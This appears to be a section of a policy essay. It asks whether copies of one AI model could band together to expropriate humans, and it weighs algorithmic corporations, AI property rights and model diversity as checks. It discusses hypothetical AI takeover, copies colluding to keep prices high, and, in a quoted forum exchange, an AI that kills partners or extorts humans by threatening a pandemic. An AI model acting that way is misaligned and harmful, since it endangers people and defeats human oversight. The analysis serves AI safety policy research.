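So the Tasmanians could make and keep an agreement, but they had no way to hold the British to it. Being able to understand an offer did not protect them, which weakens Assadi's answer about the ants. Their case does not undermine his point about shared institutions, since no Tasmanian had ever held land under British law. But the Cherokees also lost their land, despite having treaties with the United States and a favourable ruling from its Supreme Court.

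Assadi is right that most conquerors didn't take everything. The Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles, and some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule. He also tells how the Mongols planned to kill the people of northern China and turn their fields into pasture, until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to tax the farmers. These conquerors stood to gain by sparing people. A farmer can pay taxes every year and a local king can help run the country, whereas idle humans would have only their property to offer.

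### How many kinds of AI there are

The weaker AIs can check a faction only if they don't belong to it. Several companies' models now share the market, and the models in the experiments described earlier came from at least seven developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Assadi said in the AXRP interview that Claude had a very big share of business use but much less of the consumer market, so different models may lead in different parts of the economy.

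This variety helps only if the models really differ. Suppose four developers' models do 30, 25, 25 and 20 per cent of the work AIs do. The other three models could then outweigh copies of the leading one. But if the leading model and one of the 25 per cent models were similar enough to act together, they would do 55 per cent of the work.

Models from different developers are alike in some ways, including the mistakes they make. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Choosing at random among three wrong answers would produce a match a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models tended to make the same mistakes even when they came from different companies.

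Jiang and colleagues (2025) found something similar for questions without a right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time. Most answers compared it to a river, and most of the others to a weaver.

Neither result shows that different companies' models share goals. Two models may both compare time to a river because they learned from much the same text. But similar reasoning could be enough for an alliance based on correlated choice, especially if models continue to see other developers' models as highly similar to themselves, as they did in Kundu and colleagues' experiments.

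Some models might defend humans because they cared about them. Assadi said that Claude plainly loves humans. Filan replied that this is little evidence about Grok or Gemini. Assadi agreed, but thought it showed that developers know how to train such a model. A model like this would be a useful outsider because it could have reason to defend humans even if it did not expect to be the next target. The fourth premise would be false if enough of the work depended on AIs that were fond of people.

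Similar outsiders are also less likely to notice the danger as a group. Suppose ten different models each have a 20 per cent chance of seeing through a faction's false promise to rob only humans. If they judge independently, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one sees through it and warns the others. If they all make the same mistakes, that chance is still only 20 per cent, so usually nobody calls the strike.

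## Proposals to give copies separate property and separate interests

If copies of one model would not be cautious towards each other by default, governments and developers could try to make them so. In the taker's calculation, three things restrain an AI: the losses from a fight (C), the loss of outsiders' work (L) and the added risk (q) to its own wealth (W). A law could give each copy some wealth of its own, but it could not directly set the copy's goals, which determine whether the copy would mind losing that wealth to another copy.

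### How an A-corp works

The most detailed scheme for AI property is the "algorithmic corporation" (A-corp), which Arbel and colleagues propose in *How to Count AIs*. They designed it to hold AIs accountable for harm, not to protect humans from expropriation, but it would also give AIs something to lose.

An A-corp is a legal person, like an ordinary company, so it can own property, make contracts and be sued. Identifiable humans own it and AIs run it. The owner gives one AI a private key, a secret code that works as a signature, and whatever that AI signs legally counts as an act of the A-corp. Banks and sellers can check the signature against a public registry in well under a second.

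The keyholder can issue tokens that give other AIs narrower powers, such as inspecting a home network without changing it, or spending up to $100. It can cancel these tokens or let them expire. But if the keyholder gives broad powers to an AI that misuses them, the keyholder can't go to court, because the law doesn't recognise an AI as separate from its A-corp.

Arbel and colleagues expect this rule to sort AIs by their goals. Every AI needs resources, above all computing power, so a keyholder will share full control only with AIs it is confident have the same goals. If it chooses badly, the AIs will rush to spend the money before one another, and the A-corp will go bankrupt. The A-corps that survive should be those whose managers agree, and no human has to work out how many AIs each one contains.

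### One AI decides whether to copy itself

Suppose that an AI runs an A-corp that translates contracts and has $100,000. It has more work than it can handle. A copy would use $4,000 of computing power a year and bring in $9,000. Copying the weights does not copy the money, which belongs to the A-corp and moves only with the key. (If the key were written in the AI's context and the copy inherited that context, the copy would have the key too, so a careful AI would store it elsewhere.)

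If the AI only wants contracts translated well, no matter who translates them, it can give the copy the key. Arbel and colleagues imagine an instance of Claude that examines its motives, finds such a goal and infers that an exact copy must share it.

An AI that wants the money for itself would be reckless to give its copy the key, because the copy would want the money for itself too. A token that lets the copy accept jobs and buy a limited amount of computing power is safer. If checking the copy's work costs $2,000 a year, the copy still adds $3,000. The AI might let the copy spend $1,000 of that on its own projects, which is the closest an AI without legal standing can get to a wage.

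Different instructions make the decision harder. In another of Arbel and colleagues' examples, one Claude has to book a flight to Istanbul and another has to book one to Copenhagen. Both might be content as long as someone books a flight, or each might fight for its own destination. The Claude with the key could start by letting the other look up the price of a car to the airport, then give it more power as trust grows.

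The translating AI could also ask a human to register a second A-corp, then fund it with $30,000 of the AI's own money for the copy to manage. The two copies would then control separate wealth, as the precedent argument requires. But an AI that shares a goal with its copy would gain little from a second A-corp, and it would have little reason to fund one if it wanted the money for itself. Separate property is therefore more likely to arise when thousands of humans each set up an A-corp and choose the same model to run it.

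### Whether copies would care about their own A-corps

Arbel and colleagues think that an AI's goals will often become tied to its own A-corp. An AI that wants to make users happy would then want its A-corp to make them happy, and replacing one copy inside the A-corp would not frustrate that goal. They expect this partly because an AI with a say in running an A-corp can count on the A-corp to serve the AI's goals. They also think that A-corps whose AIs care about them will work better and outcompete the rest. Developers could encourage this by training whole A-corps and rewarding the group's results instead of a single model's.

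If this happened, it would greatly change the calculation. In the earlier example, nine copies that value each other's wealth a quarter as much as their own will rob the humans unless q is above 44 per cent. If they care only about their own A-corps, and can use the A-corps' wealth freely, a q of just over 11 per cent deters them.

The argument from competition has a gap, however, when the same model runs every A-corp. Suppose copies of one model run a thousand A-corps and half go bankrupt. The survivors have the same weights as the failures, so the bankruptcies have not changed the model. They have eliminated only some prompts, notes and ways of sharing power. For competition to change the model's goals, developers would have to train it on the survivors' records, or customers would have to switch to another model.

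A company would not want its AI to go easy on a competitor because the competitor uses the same model, and it might well switch to another model if that happened. Developers would therefore have a commercial reason to make each copy loyal to the business it works for. But copies that quietly favoured each other could also prosper, for example by keeping prices high, and their owners might not complain while profits were good.

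### When the copies want the same thing

A-corps do little to divide copies that already have a common goal. Arbel and colleagues' own reasoning implies that such copies will share keys freely, so they may end up inside one enormous A-corp. A court would then know whom to fine, which is the purpose of the scheme. But this would not help humans who rely on the fear of precedent, because the copies would still be a single faction.

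Even if human owners kept the A-corps apart, the copies could use the separation to their advantage. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which the owners of an A-corp normally lose no more than they have put into it. Suppose that a group of copies controls assets worth 90 and could steal 20, with a 90 per cent risk of getting caught. The group can expect to gain 2 from the theft. It can expect to lose 81 if all its assets are at stake, but only 0.9 if it acts through an A-corp that holds 1.

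The proposal partly addresses this problem. Registering and funding many A-corps costs money, and courts can make owners pay personally if they give an A-corp too little capital or mix its assets with their own. Those rules work best when one human owns all the A-corps involved. If the copies worked for different owners who knew nothing of the plan, a court would have to show that the copies had acted together, which they might have done without exchanging a message.

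Human ownership is a further problem for the precedent argument. Arbel and colleagues note that an owner could take all of an A-corp's assets as dividends and close it down, although an owner pleased with the results might let the AIs spend some of the money on their own goals. Suppose that nine A-corps hold 10 each, and that the owners let the AIs use 4 of each 10 as they like. If the AIs rob humans of everything, the AIs in each A-corp gain the other 6 it holds and 1.1 from the humans' remaining property, or 7.1 in total. They have only 4 of their own to lose, so even the certainty of losing it later would not deter them. If a later robber would also take the spoils, q would have to be above 64 per cent to deter them.

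The A-corp, which humans own, makes AIs easier to govern while courts are stronger than the AIs, but human ownership also gives the AIs a reason to rob the owners once courts lose that advantage. AIs that owned their property outright, as Assadi proposes, would have more to lose than AIs in an A-corp and would have no owner to get rid of.

### When the copies want things for themselves

Making copies care about their own wealth makes them more afraid of losing it, but also makes them want more. *Consider granting AIs freedom*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AIs with legal rights would have less reason to deceive people or escape, because they could pursue their goals openly. A commenter objected that owning property does not remove the motive for crime. An AI that wants paperclips can make more of them if it can own things, and perhaps more still if it also secretly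 starts a pandemic. The commenter imagined an AI whose human business partners manage their side of a contract badly. The AI could double its wealth if they died, so it kills them despite a 40 per cent chance of getting caught.

The reply in the same discussion argued that people also want different things and mostly live in peace. It cited Fearon's argument that rational parties fight when bargaining fails, not simply because their goals differ. An AI of roughly human ability would also risk being switched off, which would stop it from making paperclips. The commenter answered that the bargain might amount to extortion. The AI could demand money for not starting a pandemic, and once humans had paid, it or another AI could demand far more. Copies could make this problem worse, because if one copy's threat works, the others have good reason to think theirs will too.

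Developers might reduce the danger by giving AIs goals in which each extra unit of wealth matters less than the one before. Suppose a copy values its wealth by the square root. Going from 10 to 11.1 then raises its satisfaction from 3.16 to 3.33, while losing everything reduces it to zero. A q of just over 5 per cent is enough to deter it, about half the figure for a copy that values every unit equally and could also lose what it took. Such a copy would also have less reason to fight other copies over small gains. But nobody yet knows how to give an AI a goal this precise.

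Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to AI property instead. AIs would keep their rights only if they did not use their wealth to buy weapons or political influence, or to make themselves more capable without human oversight. Regulators could require records of how AIs used computing power. The penalty for a breach would depend on how much closer it brought the AI to being ungovernable, since the breach might not have harmed anyone yet.

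Salib and Goldstein think property rights are more likely to reduce the danger from AIs than to increase it. In their model, an AI strong enough to threaten humans but too weak to win without heavy losses will attack anyway if it has no rights. Rights increase the danger only if the AI uses its new wealth to become so powerful that it could attack with almost no losses and would gain nothing from trading with humans. A group of copies could reach that point together while each copy was still far from it, and a regulator who checked them one at a time would find only many owners with modest wealth.

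For a similar reason, Salib and Goldstein oppose letting AIs copy themselves without oversight. They warn that property rights might no longer give AIs a reason to stay peaceful if they could easily coordinate with many copies. A limit on copying would keep W spread among more kinds of AI, but it would have to apply to developers too, since they make most of the copies.

### Bringing many kinds of AI in gradually

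Guive Assadi wants many kinds of AI to enter the existing property system over a long period, while they still work alongside people, and he relies less on dividing any one model. The AIs would build up savings, which would raise W, and come to depend on other owners' work, which would raise L. He also thinks the variety of AIs would make it harder for them to agree on a new rule that left humans out, so more of them would worry about where the taking would stop, which would raise q.

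If AIs varied in ability, a rule that denied property to humans might also threaten some AIs. Suppose, for illustration, that humans score 1 for skill at coordinating and every AI scores 9. A rule that only skilled coordinators may own property then has an obvious cutoff. If AIs instead score anything from 2 to 10, a cutoff at 7 makes enemies of the AIs that score 6, and those that score 7 have to wonder whether the next cutoff will be 8.

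Assadi expects integration to be slow because AIs' abilities are uneven. People who are good at rotating shapes in their heads also tend to have large vocabularies, which is why a few tests can predict how well someone will do a job. AIs' abilities are also correlated, but in a different pattern. When he wrote, the best models could solve olympiad mathematics problems but had trouble booking a flight. If that unevenness lasts, AIs will pass people in one task after another instead of all at once, which would allow the long period of shared property law that his argument assumes. He acknowledges that the plan depends on this, and that the faster AI takes off, the less the plan helps.

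Slow progress does not guarantee variety, though, because one model's copies could still end up with most of the AI wealth, and they would all score 9 in the example above. L would also shrink as the model learned to do jobs for which it had once depended on others.

A slow start would help more with AIs that wanted wealth for themselves. Courts could deal with thefts and frauds while the AIs responsible were still weak, and developers could learn which kinds of training made AIs greedy.

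The plan also has to overcome companies' reluctance to pay their AIs. Salib and Goldstein doubt that developers would give obsolete models bank accounts unless the law required it. If the law did require it, companies might train AIs that wanted to repay their costs, as Assadi hopes. That might make the AIs safer to live with, but it would not make the copies more afraid of each other, because they would share the goal of repaying the same company and would have less to lose as they handed over more money.

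### Keeping models different on purpose

Keeping AI models varied may therefore require a separate policy. Arbel and colleagues suggest that voters could try to prevent "a monoculture of AI goals" by requiring developers to diversify both pre-training, in which a model learns from a large amount of text, and the later training that shapes its behaviour. They mention this in passing, as one of several political remedies, and do not say how different the training would have to be.

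Such a policy would aim mainly to raise C and L, because AIs outside the faction could fight or refuse to work. It would also raise q if those AIs might one day be strong enough to rob the faction. It could work even if every copy of a model shared one goal, because it does not depend on making copies distrust each other. It would fail if models with different training still wanted the same outcome, as they might if every developer trained its models to serve the same ideal.

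The cheapest way to get variety would be to fine-tune one model in many ways. In 2020, AI safety researchers were debating how much variety this would produce. If a model's goals are largely fixed by the time it becomes generally capable, later fine-tuning may only change which task it does, and a thousand fine-tuned copies would still have largely the same goals. If its goals depend heavily on fine-tuning, AIs built by the same method could still have different goals. The insecure-code experiment described earlier shows that fine-tuning can change more than a skill, but that change was accidental, and developers would need a reliable method for giving copies different goals.

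Variety also changes how AIs are likely to fail. Suppose that any newly trained model has a 10 per cent chance of having goals hostile to humans. If the world relies on one model, there is a 10 per cent chance that all its AIs are hostile. If it relies equally on five models that go wrong independently, the chance that at least one is hostile rises to 41 per cent, but the chance that a majority are hostile falls below 1 per cent. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the friendly majority can contain a hostile minority without a ruinous war. Five rival models might also find it harder to settle disputes than copies of one model would, and humans could lose a great deal in a conflict that had nothing to do with them. Developers who use similar methods would probably make similar mistakes, which would make the five-model world less safe than these figures suggest.

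Market incentives, however, favor similar models. Training a leading model costs far more than running one more copy of it, so most businesses will rent an existing model. A developer or government that trains its own has reason to follow a method that has already worked, since a failed attempt could waste billions. Developers also use their current models to help build the next ones, which may pass on the same habits. A-corps could add to this similarity. Arbel and colleagues expect users to discover which models manage A-corps best, and everyone might then choose the same one.

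A whole economy might still be able to afford the extra cost of using a variety of models. Suppose that training a model costs $10 billion, that each generation lasts two years, and that the world spends $200 billion a year on running AIs. Training five models separately instead of one would add $40 billion per generation, or 10 per cent of the $400 billion spent on running AIs over those two years. But few businesses would voluntarily give up the best model, because each would bear the whole loss itself while the added safety was shared with everyone.

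A government could instead limit the share of AI work that any one model does. If the limit were 20 per cent, copies of a single model could not outweigh the rest. The limit would have to count fine-tunes and close successors as the same model, or a developer could avoid it by changing the weights slightly and renaming the model. Inspectors could trace which model came from which, but would find it much harder to tell whether two models with separate origins had the same goals.
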